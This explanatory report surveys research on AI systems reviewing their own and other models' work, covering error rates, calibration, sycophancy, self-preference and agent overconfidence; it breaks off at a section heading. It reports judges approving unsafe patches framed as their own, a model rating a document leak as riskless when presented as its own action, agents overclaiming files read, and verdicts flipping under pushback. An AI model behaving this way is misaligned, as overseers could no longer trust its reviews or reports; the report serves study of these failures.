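# How reliably AI systems audit their own work and that of similar systems

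## What an AI audit report claims, and the ways it can be wrong

In an AI audit, an AI system, usually a large language model, examines a piece of work and reports the problems it finds. The work may be a change to a program, a scientific paper or the behaviour of another AI system. Some reviewers return only a verdict of accept or reject. Others list their findings, with a severity and confidence rating for each, and report how much of the material they examined.

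Reviews like this are now common in software. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, the company's Copilot tool does more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, a site where developers keep and discuss shared code, and over 12,000 organisations run it automatically on every proposed change. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The value of such a review depends on how far people can believe its report, which contains several claims.

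### Five claims in one finding

Here is a short audit report, invented for illustration. An AI reviewer has examined a payments program of 40 files.

> In refunds.py, line 88, a slow reply from the bank makes the program send the same refund twice. Type: logic error. Severity: critical. Confidence: 90%. Scope: I read all 40 files in full.

The reviewer's first claim is that the problem exists. If the bank rejects any second request with the same reference number, no customer ever gets two refunds, and the finding is false even if the reasoning about line 88 looked sensible. The reviewer can also make the opposite error and fail to mention a real problem, such as one on line 140. A missed problem is harder to check for than a false finding, because someone has to go through the code again or know beforehand what is wrong with it.

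The reviewer also names the type of defect, and can get this wrong even when the defect is real. If the double refund does happen but comes from a time limit set too short in a configuration file, the reviewer has reported a real problem but misidentified its cause, and the developer may repair the wrong thing. A researcher who scores only the verdict would miss this. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, therefore grades the explanation separately, by whether it locates the defect, partly locates it, blames a different one or never mentions it. Type also matters because many audits run separate checks, called lenses, for mathematics, citations, security and so on, and a reviewer may be reliable with one lens and poor with another.

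Calling a bug "critical" is a claim about its severity. If the double refund can happen only in test mode, the bug is real but the rating is too high. This is severity inflation. Rating a serious problem as minor may do more damage, because busy people read such lists from the top. Severity has no natural unit, so a wrong rating is harder to identify than a false finding. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, grade errors in papers as subtle, clear or blatant. For numbers, their scale runs from a mismatch in the second decimal place, through a digit swap, to percentages that add up to more than 100%. They warn that the grades do not carry over from one type of error to another. A blatant error is also not necessarily harmful. Percentages that add up to 103% may not affect a paper's conclusion, while a subtle mistake in a formula could overturn it.

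The 90% is a claim about the reviewer's own judgment. A single wrong finding can hardly refute it, because a reviewer who is right nine times in ten is still wrong once. The figure can only be tested by checking whether about 90% of many such findings are correct.

The last claim is coverage, the reviewer's statement of how much it examined. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a file with no reported problems was checked. If the reviewer opened 31 of the 40 files, its finding on line 88 may be correct, but a reader has no grounds to think the other nine files are clean. "Examined" also needs a definition. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) studies agents, which are models that open files and run commands on their own. It counts a file as touched once the agent has seen at least one line that occurs in no other file. This standard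 is lenient, because an agent that sees only a file's first line can meet it and miss a bug on line 20.

### What settles whether a finding is true

To call any of these claims wrong, people need a ground truth, which is the right answer they check a finding against. Adjudication is the procedure they use to decide whether the finding is true.

The easiest way to get ground truth for code is to test it, by running the program and comparing what it does with what it should do. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) pairs a correct program with a buggy one for the same written requirement, so a reviewer can err by rejecting the first or accepting the second. But a test covers only the cases that somebody thought of, and it checks those only if it is run. Farrag, who repeated the study, found that the released code for one set of problems defined its tests but never ran them.

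Other researchers use human judgments as ground truth. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, uses the issues that human reviewers raised on 350 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program). By that standard, a real problem that every reviewer missed can look like a false finding. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what enters a project, judged 296 AI-written pull requests. They could reject a change for poor code quality as well as for failing to work, so their standard was broader than any test's. GitHub also tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions and whether developers resolve a flagged issue before they merge the change. Those signals measure whether developers found a comment worth acting on, which is not quite the same as whether the comment was correct. Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026), in *ReviewBench*, combine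 several sources of ground truth, which is reasonable because each has weaknesses.

AI review of scientific papers also reached production scale in 2026, as Zubeldia and colleagues note. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) report in *HALLMARK* that ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, ran an automated reference checker and rejected papers with confirmed fabricated citations before they went to reviewers. A citation can be checked against a bibliographic database or the cited paper itself, a calculation by redoing it, and a formula with computer algebra. Zubeldia and colleagues leave out questions such as whether a study is original or important, which have no clear ground truth. Even for citations, the right answer can be unclear. Kim and colleagues ask whether a real paper cited with the wrong venue counts as a hallucination. Conferences have no agreed answer, so the same flag could be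 correct at one conference and wrong at another.

In security, AI reviewers search code for flaws that an attacker could use. Researchers test them on code samples labeled vulnerable or benign. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) stresses that both kinds matter, because anything that makes a reviewer more likely to flag code will affect its verdicts on both. Outside these tests, the best evidence that a reported flaw is real is a working attack, and the next best is the maintainers' agreement.

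Developers also use models to evaluate models. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a coding agent that critiques its own code before approval and an assistant that decides whether its next action is safe to carry out. The ground truth for such evaluations may be a test result, a human rating of the risk or, for statements about what an agent did, the log of its actions. Ground truth is hardest to establish for hidden tendencies, because nobody knows the correct answer unless researchers trained the tendency into the model on purpose.

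The adjudicator can err too, whether human or machine, though statisticians have ways to correct for a judge whose error rates they know.

### Detection, false alarms and false findings

When the real problems are known, people describe a reviewer by three numbers. The detection rate is the fraction of real problems that it reports. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of items without problems that it rejects. The false-positive share is the fraction of its reported findings that are false. The last two sound alike and count the same mistakes, but they divide by different totals, so one can be fifteen times the other.

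Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 functions, of which 20 are defective. It catches 80% of the defective ones and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The reviewer reports 65 findings, of which 16 are true and 49 are false. Its false-alarm rate is 5%, because it wrongly flags 49 of the 980 cases that have no real problem. Its false-positive share is about 75%, because 49 of its 65 findings are false. A vendor who advertises the 5% and a developer who complains that about three in four findings are wrong are therefore both correct.

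The gap comes from the base rate, the fraction of items that are defective to begin with. Sound functions outnumber defective ones by 49 to 1, so a small slice of the sound ones is still bigger than most of the defective ones. If p is the base rate, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, then

false-positive share = a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + dp].

If 200 of the thousand functions were defective instead of 20, the same reviewer would report 160 true findings and 40 false ones, so only a fifth of its findings would be false. A figure from a benchmark in which half of the programs are buggy is therefore of little use for judging a mature codebase until someone puts the codebase's real base rate into the formula. Farrag does this by converting rates into expected outcomes per 100 submissions, of which 10 are buggy, and more researchers should do the same.

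In this example, lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than raising the detection rate. If the detection rate rises from 80% to 100%, 71% of the findings are still false. If the false-alarm rate instead falls from 5% to 1%, about 38% are false. Kim and colleagues explain that, at a given base rate, the share of true findings depends on the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. With the original rates, that ratio is 16, and multiplying it by the starting odds of 20 to 980 gives 16 true findings to 49 false ones.

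Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. The reviewer in the table is right about 947 functions out of 1,000, but a reviewer that passed everything unread would be right about 980. The audit is still useful, because only 4 of the 935 functions it passed are defective, about 0.4%, compared with 2% before the review. The 49 false findings take someone time to check, and in the survey that Kerner describes, 74% said that a person checks the AI tool's findings at least most of the time.

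Papers define "false positive" and "false negative" differently. Kim and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the fraction of valid citations that a checker wrongly flags, which this report calls the false-alarm rate. Zubeldia and colleagues use nearly the same phrase for a false-positive share, the fraction of a reviewer's flags that are clearly false, measured on papers without planted errors. Jin and Chen treat "this code is correct" as the positive answer, so their "false negative" is a correct program that the reviewer rejects, which most other people would call a false positive. Farrag avoids this ambiguity by using "false rejection" and "false acceptance".

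The three numbers also require different information to measure. The false-positive share only requires checking whether each reported finding is a real problem. The detection rate requires knowing every real problem in the material, which nobody does in ordinary use, so evaluators plant known errors. The false-alarm rate requires a countable set of sound items. Functions and citations can be counted, but a 20-page paper can attract any number of complaints, so it isn't obvious what the denominator would be.

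### What a stated confidence is worth

The confidence a reviewer states in its findings can be wrong. A reviewer is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it states 90% confidence in each of 100 findings and 90 are true, it is well calibrated. If 60 are true, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A common summary, the expected calibration error, groups findings by stated confidence, measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages those gaps, weighted by group size. For example, suppose a reviewer states 90% confidence in half of its findings and 50% in the other half. If 60% of the first half and 40% of the second half are true, the gaps are 30 and 10 points, and the expected calibration error is 20 points.

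Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For audit findings, this is the probability that a randomly chosen true finding has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. If a reviewer gives two true findings 90% and 60% confidence, and two false ones 70% and 30%, the true finding has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs (all but 60% against 70%), so the AUROC is 0.75. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5 on average.

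A reviewer can have either property without the other. In the earlier example, where 16 of 65 findings were true, a reviewer that gave all 65 a 25% chance of being true would be almost perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding which to check first. A reviewer whose estimates are all far too high may still rank its findings well, and that fault is easier to fix. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) points out that standard recalibration methods keep the order of the estimates. They can therefore improve calibration without changing the AUROC.

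The distinction matters when someone tries to make a reviewer more careful. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compare a reviewer asked to judge whether a change is correct with one asked to find bugs in it. If the bug-finding reviewer gives lower estimates of the chance that a change is correct, and they are lower by the same amount for good and bad changes, an overconfident model has become better calibrated but no better at telling good changes from bad ones. If its estimates fall further for the bad changes, it has become better at telling them apart.

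### Biases that look alike

Sycophancy means shifting a judgment towards what the asker seems to want. For example, a developer writes, "I've been over this and it's fine, can you confirm?", and the AI reviewer approves a change it would have rejected after a neutral request. Agreement alone doesn't prove sycophancy, since the developer may be right. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) therefore sets three conditions: a cue from the user, a shift towards it and a loss of independent judgment. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) is stricter, counting agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim is false, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and the model has shown under a neutral prompt that it knows the right answer. This rules out errors caused by ignorance. It classes telling the user "You are brilliant" as a separate behaviour, sycophantic praise. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026)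 describes the usual experiment, which varies the user's signal and checks whether the judgment changes with it.

Self-preference means rating one's own output above equally good output from others. It can occur even when the person asking has expressed no opinion. For example, an AI reviewer might compare two equally readable patches that pass the same tests, one from its own model and one from a competitor's, and rank its own model's patch higher. The definition specifies equally good output because, as Khullar and colleagues point out, a strong model may favor its own answers simply for being better.

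Self-attribution bias occurs when an AI reviewer rates a patch as safer when it is presented as something the reviewer just wrote in the same conversation than when it is presented as pasted in by a user. The patch is identical in both cases, so its quality and style cannot explain the difference.

Overconfidence can occur even when an agent favours no author and gets no hint. For example, an agent may give each of its patches an 85% chance of working when only a third of them work. Overclaiming is a false account of work done, as when the reviewer of the payments program reports that it read all 40 files but its log lists only 31. Smyth and colleagues distinguish overclaiming from hallucination because people check it against the agent's own record rather than the outside world. People can apply their definition without guessing the agent's intent, and the report is still an overclaim even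 if the nine unread files have no faults.

A reviewer with some of these faults can be too harsh as well as too lenient. In the same report, it can approve its own broken function and report a critical fault in a sound one. One likely reason is that it accepts the premise of the request. "Check that your patch works" implies that the patch works, and "find and fix the bug" implies that there is a bug. Farrag mentions agreement with the premise as a possible explanation for why models edit correct code when asked to fix a bug, and Jin and Chen call excessive fault-finding over-correction. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) covers a more direct form of pressure, in which someone falsely tells an agent that its correct work is faulty.

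Another, simpler reason may be that a finding is also the reviewer's own work. A reviewer that is uncritical of what it has just produced won't go back to check whether the bank rejects duplicate requests, or whether "critical" was too strong a word. Being uncritical of its code lowers its detection rate, while being uncritical of its findings raises the false-positive share and inflates severity. An empty report also looks like idleness, which encourages reviewers to report something. GitHub tries to resist this, and says that its tool makes no comment in 29% of reviews. The two errors do not cancel out. Telling a reviewer to be harsher may well turn up more of its own bugs, but it will probably also add false findings.

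## Experiments that change who wrote the work or what the asker wants to hear

Researchers usually call a model that rates work a judge. When a judge gives its own patch 8 out of 10 and a competitor's patch 6, it may be biased, or it may have written the better patch. The scores would be the same in either case, so to measure bias, researchers need a comparison that controls for quality.

One way to separate bias from quality is to use tasks with checkable answers. If a judge prefers its own program but tests show that only the other program works, quality can't explain the preference. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), stronger models showed more self-preference on such tasks, but often because their answers were better. Judges still preferred their own wrong answers mainly on questions where they had done badly themselves.

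Even that may have nothing to do with authorship. A model that misunderstands a question will answer it wrongly and, when judging that answer later, will probably miss the error. It might rate the same wrong answer just as highly if another model had written it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, correct for this by comparing a judge's votes when it evaluates itself with its votes when it evaluates another model. After the correction, only 51% of the examples behind earlier findings were still statistically significant, but these accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

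For open-ended work, researchers can ask a model to choose between its own answer and one of equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests and two other models, versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, score the answers. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and another whose score was within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and counted only the choices that stayed the same. As a baseline, they measured how often the judge consistently picked a given answer when neither was its own.

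Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Self-preference averaged less than two percentage points across all 20 models, so a small average can hide large biases in both directions. The method's weak point is that two models decided which answers were equal in quality. When three human experts grouped answers by quality, they agreed with the models on 79.8% of pairs, though the researchers had deliberately chosen hard cases.

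Researchers can also hide the author's identity, or give the judge a false one.

### One patch in three places

Khullar and colleagues keep the work the same and change where it appears in the conversation. In the neutral format, a user pastes a patch into a new conversation and asks for a rating. In the previous-turn format, the patch appears as the model's last message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply. The last two formats imply that the model is the author.

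The team tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on several kinds of work. For code correctness, the models tried to fix real bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of issues from open-source projects, and rated their fixes from 0 to 10. The team used the projects' own tests to determine whether each fix was correct, and chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve so that wrong fixes would be plausible. For code security, the team added comments to the source files that looked like maintainers' notes but steered the models towards unsafe code, such as database queries open to attack. They kept only the patches in which a model had followed these comments, and asked models to rate each patch's risk or decide whether to approve it.

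Two other datasets covered computer actions. One contained 200 situations whose risk the researchers had estimated themselves, half of them phishing or scam emails. In the other, an assistant with access to a company's email faced the threat of replacement and could leak confidential documents. Simpler tests used multiple-choice questions and essays about moral dilemmas.

In one of the security settings, the implied authorship made a model five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch. It also made GPT-5 worse at distinguishing its own bug fixes that passed the tests from those that failed. In the neutral format, GPT-5 had about a 1% chance of rating a failing fix above a passing one (AUROC 0.99). That chance rose to about 8% in the previous-turn format (AUROC 0.92) and 11% in the same-turn format (AUROC 0.89).

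Ratings rose more for failing fixes than for passing ones, so a developer can't compensate by raising the pass mark alone. Some individual ratings reversed. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 in the neutral format and at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

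The effect depended on the model having actually written the work. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes in the formats that implied it had written them, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. In the essay test, where the models hadn't written the essays, seven of the ten rated an essay more harshly when it appeared to be their own. In the computer-use situations, however, ratings shifted even when the model rating an action hadn't produced it.

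A developer who tests a reviewer on stored patches from other sources would measure an AUROC of 0.99, then get 0.89 when using it to review its own patches. The wording of the prompts is unlikely to have caused the drop, since the same wording had little effect on other models' patches.

The team later checked whether models judge their own patches more leniently in the neutral format, which gives no hint of the author, and found hardly any leniency. GPT-5 could judge its own fixes well as long as they were presented as someone else's. However, the experiments used short, simple tasks, and the team didn't study long sessions in which an agent works through dozens of steps before reviewing the result.

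### What a label does

In the neutral format, Khullar and colleagues also told the judge that an insecure patch was its own or another model's, or said nothing about its origin. Each judge's average ratings were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Where the patch appeared in the conversation affected the ratings much more than a sentence about who wrote it.

Labels look more powerful in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). To remove writing style from the comparison, the team had ten models choose from the same list of 200 one-sentence story elements, such as events and characters. Each model picked the 20 it judged most useful for a story, and repeated this 30 times. The choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind half of the selections, compared with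 10% by chance.

The ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Seven rated their own selections higher on average than the others'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. The team therefore adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. They also left out two judges that gave almost everything one of two neighbouring scores. This left a self-preference of 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, but an analysis that allowed the bias to differ between judges still found no significant self-preference.

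Next, the team matched each judge's own selections with others that it had rated about equally, and labelled each selection "your own selection" or "another language model". Half of the labels were false. A selection scored 0.43 points higher with the self-label than with the other label, while its true author made no measurable difference. All ten judges favoured selections with the self-label. Six of them rated work labelled as their own higher than they had without a label, and work labelled as another model's lower.

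The team repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, after a separate model had made their style more uniform. Labeling the proposals as the judge's own work raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

Much of the apparent disagreement between the two teams about explicit labels disappears when their results are put on the same scale. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7. The half point that Khullar's team treats as small is 5% of the range from 0 to 10, and the shift for research proposals is about 2% of its range. Khullar's team compares the effect of labels with the much larger effect of the conversation format, while Chae and colleagues compare it with zero, the effect a label should have on identical work.

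Some of the difference may still be real. A judge can check whether a database query is insecure, but the originality of 20 story elements is a matter of taste, so a label could influence that score more. Chae and colleagues haven't tested labels on work with checkable answers. Leaving the author's name out of a review request would be sensible in any case, since it has no drawback.

### Blind judges that still pass their own mistakes

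Both teams found little self-preference when the judge had no clue about who wrote the work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports a different result. Twelve models solved programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and judged the solutions. The judge never learned who had written a program, and for each of 5,685 tests it only had to say whether the program would pass.

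The team measured how often each judge wrongly predicted a pass on tests that a program failed. They divided the rate for the judge's own programs by the rate for programs from unrelated models. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. The ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of the 12 judges. It was between about 1.2 and 2.2 for six of these, 6.0 for the open-weight model GPT-oss-120B, and 20 for GPT-5.

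GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its answers correct. Its errors were rare overall but far more common when it judged its own failures, which explains its ratio. The effect was weaker on a benchmark of simple instructions such as "no commas", where 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1 but only two were statistically significant.

A strong programmer's remaining mistakes might just be harder to spot. To check this, the team grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty probably explains more of its result.

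This check can't rule out mistakes that GPT-5 in particular has trouble noticing. If GPT-5 misreads a problem, it will write a program for the wrong task, and it may misread the problem the same way when judging. The program would then look correct to GPT-5 no matter who wrote it, so part of the ratio could come from a repeated misunderstanding instead of favouritism. This explanation would also fit the blind ratings of story elements, where there was no right answer to misunderstand. It fits less well with the neutral ratings of bug fixes, in which GPT-5 separated its own good and bad patches almost perfectly. Someone who relies on the review is left with a broken program in either case, but hiding the author can help only against favouritism.

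A judge may also recognise its own writing without any label. This self-recognition hypothesis goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) tested it by replacing two words in a judge's answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own answers less often, and were less likely to prefer their own answer when it was the wrong one.

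The researchers also tried to remove the difference in style by having the judge rewrite the competitor's answer in its own words. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. With no stylistic difference left, the judges apparently chose the answer they agreed with. The bias seems to come partly from recognition and partly from a model's tendency to repeat its own opinions.

The same model can appear to favour its own work in one experiment and disfavour it in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured its own answers to everyday requests by 23 points, but it wrongly passed its own failed attempts at programming tests 1.8 times as often as other models' failed attempts. A developer therefore can't assume that a bias measured on one task will hold for every other task.

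Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. Since these criteria have no objectively correct verdicts, the team used a majority vote of five models as the reference. After adjusting for each model's general strictness, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, by almost 11. The bias was stronger for criteria that describe a fault and deduct points if it is present, which is a bad sign for audits because they consist largely of looking for faults.

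### Preference for the judge's own family

A developer might avoid self-review by having a different model from the same company judge the work, but the two models share training methods and data. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this overlap affects judgments, using four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own answers.

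To measure bias, the team took each family's answers in turn and compared the support from the judge in that family with the average support from the other three judges. Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for the other families' answers would be misleading, because the answers differed in quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62% of the support available to them and gave the other families 46% on average. This 16-point gap is not a reliable measure of bias, because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the set and the other judges also gave them strong support. The Yi judge appears perfectly neutral by the same calculation because Yi's answers were the weakest.

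| Family of the answers | Support from own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

(The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.) All four differences are positive, and they average 6.7 points. Answer quality doesn't seem to explain them. Two researchers with training in the field compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing their origin, and agreed on 266. Taking their verdicts into account left the family effect almost unchanged.

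Familiarity may explain more of the judge's preference for answers from its own family. Those answers were about twice as predictable to the judge per token (a word or part of one). When the team added predictability to their statistical model, the preference shrank by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, because an answer could be both more predictable and better by the judge's standards.

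The family effect can change results. When one judge on a panel came from the same model family as one of the candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. Answer order was a bigger problem for these judges, who picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases after the two answers changed places. The models date from 2024 and the prompts were open-ended chat requests, so the size of the effect may differ for current models or for code.

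### What reduces the bias

The best-supported remedy, and one of the simplest, is to have the model review its work in a new conversation, as text from a user. In the bug-fix experiments, a judge that saw its work this way distinguished correct fixes from incorrect ones almost perfectly. Asking for a review at the end of the session in which the agent wrote the code saves some computation, because the model has already processed the material, but produces a worse review. A new conversation only removes the implication that the model wrote the work, so it won't correct a misunderstanding that the model repeats each time it reads the problem.

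Yang and colleagues tried to reduce self-preference by having the judge compare two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of scoring each answer separately. The answer that won most of the five comparisons won overall. In four models with a strong bias towards their own answers, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The reduction was 69.9% for one of them, LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the other three must have averaged much less. The models could still tell clearly better answers from worse ones about as well as before.

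Pombal and colleagues found that combining judges from five model families by majority vote also reduced self-preference, though some remained. The combined verdicts were at least as accurate as those of the individual judges.

The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning reduces a judge's bias toward its own work. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, judges that reasoned at length before their verdict were less likely to favour their own wrong answers. Khullar and colleagues gave a judge different amounts of hidden reasoning and saw no consistent improvement, and Pombal's team found no benefit on simple instructions. Yang and colleagues found that asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse. The results may differ because reasoning lets a judge solve the problem again and notice its error, but does little to reduce a preference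 for its own style or for work it seems to have produced.

Some judges are lenient with everyone's work, not just their own. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, assessed explanations of why a system had denied somebody's request. Asked whether the reasons in an explanation were true, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations at least 4 out of 5. These ratings were barely related to whether the explanation was faithful (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56), and were only slightly better at identifying explanations that would help the person get the request allowed. The results barely changed when each judge's own explanations were left out.

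The researchers also asked a more concrete question, whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed, and this made much more difference. GPT-6 Luna's answers had an AUROC of 0.97 for identifying the helpful explanations, compared with 0.62 for its ratings of correctness. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67, so the judge also has to be able to answer the question. For a code review, the equivalent might be to ask what the program would do with a particular input instead of whether the code is correct.

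### When the user disagrees with the verdict

A reviewer with no bias towards its own work may still give way to the person who asked for the review. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested this with eight models and multiple-choice questions from five datasets. When a model disagreed with another model on a question, they showed it the other model's argument. In one version, a user presented the argument as an objection to the model's answer. In another, the model saw both answers side by side and had to pick the more accurate one.

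The models accepted the same argument more often when a user raised it as an objection. Detailed reasoning made an objection more persuasive, even when its conclusion was wrong. Casual remarks such as "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" also influenced the models more than formally worded critiques did, although they gave little or no justification. A developer who disputes a finding would therefore do better to give a judge the finding and the objection side by side than to argue with the reviewer that made the finding.

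Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, measured how often AI judges change a verdict they have already given. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini compare 100 pairs of answers each. Repeating the same request changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and neutrally asking the judges to reconsider changed none. They then argued for the answer the judge had rejected by expressing doubt, citing experts who disagreed, or giving reasons for the other answer. This flipped 49% of the verdicts overall. Citing experts was the most effective method and flipped 74%.

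A good judge should sometimes change its mind, but it should give up wrong verdicts more readily than correct ones. Dutta and Moharir had human preferences for 86 of the pairs and counted a verdict as correct if it matched the preference. Pushback flipped 54% of the wrong verdicts and 45% of the correct ones. Because 68% of the verdicts were correct at first, this made them less accurate overall. Out of 100 verdicts, about 31 correct ones would become wrong and 17 wrong ones would become correct, leaving 54 correct.

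The 45% is close to a worst case, because the challenge always opposed the verdict. In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for without regard to the verdict, so about half of the challenges supported it. The share of flipped verdicts fell to 19.4%, or 31.7% when the challenges cited experts.

The published figures imply that these flips moved about 9 in 100 verdicts towards the answer that the challenge argued for and 11 in 100 away from it. A sycophantic judge would have moved towards it. Some judges may treat any challenge as a sign that they made a mistake, which would make them unreliable under questioning but not sycophantic in the strict sense. It's unclear why the flips in the first test followed the argument so much more closely.

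Both judges are 2024 models, and newer ones may change their verdicts less often under pressure. The experiment also only covers pressure after a verdict. A developer who says at the start "this is my work" or "I'm hoping to merge this today" could influence the reviewer's first verdict, and we can't estimate the size of that effect from the flip rates.

The judges stated at least 70% confidence in every verdict, including those that flipped, so their stated confidence gave no useful warning of a flip. When a judge changed its verdict, it usually wrote a new justification that had little in common with the old one, and rarely pointed to an error in its earlier reasoning.

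## Tests of whether agents know that their own work failed

The judges that Dutta and Moharir questioned were highly confident even in verdicts they soon dropped. Agents can also state how confident they are in their own finished work, and researchers can check those estimates by running tests. If an agent reported much lower confidence in its broken patches than in its working ones, a developer would know which patches to look at first.

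The question predates agents. Kadavath and colleagues showed in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. But in 2024 results summarised by Kaddour and colleagues, models that tried to correct their reasoning without outside feedback often ended up with worse answers, and performance on planning tasks collapsed when models critiqued their own plans. Without new information such as a test result, a model has to find the error using the same judgment that missed it.

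### One hundred coding tasks

Kaddour's team studied agents doing work that takes many steps, using 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems whose solutions average 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. A second agent, running on the same model as the first, estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not see the test results.

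The second agent gave estimates at three stages. Before the work it had only the task description and the repository. During the work it also had a record of the steps so far, and afterwards it had the finished patch. In one version of the final review, the agent was prompted to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before the work | Estimate after, plain review | Estimate after, bug-finding review |
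|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

In a plain review, all three models expected at least twice as many successes as they achieved. Across all models and methods, the agents gave 62% of failed attempts at least a 70% chance of success, but gave only 11% of successful attempts less than a 30% chance. One would expect this asymmetry if the agents gave high estimates almost regardless of whether an attempt had succeeded.

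The plain reviews were also poor at separating good patches from bad ones. Their AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini, where chance is 0.5. These figures are imprecise because each model solved only 22 to 35 tasks. The 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and from 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude, so the reviews may have been no better than guessing or moderately useful.

All three models did slightly better before there was a patch to look at, with AUROCs of 0.62, 0.64 and 0.53, but none of these differences is statistically significant. If the pattern is real, a likely reason is that a tidy patch looks convincing and distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was.

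Self-preference can't explain the overconfidence. On a subset of 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average success estimate of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. All four averages were too high, even though only GPT favored its own patches. The models' shared preference for GPT's patches may not have been a bias, since GPT solved more of the 100 tasks.

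### Confidence while the agent works

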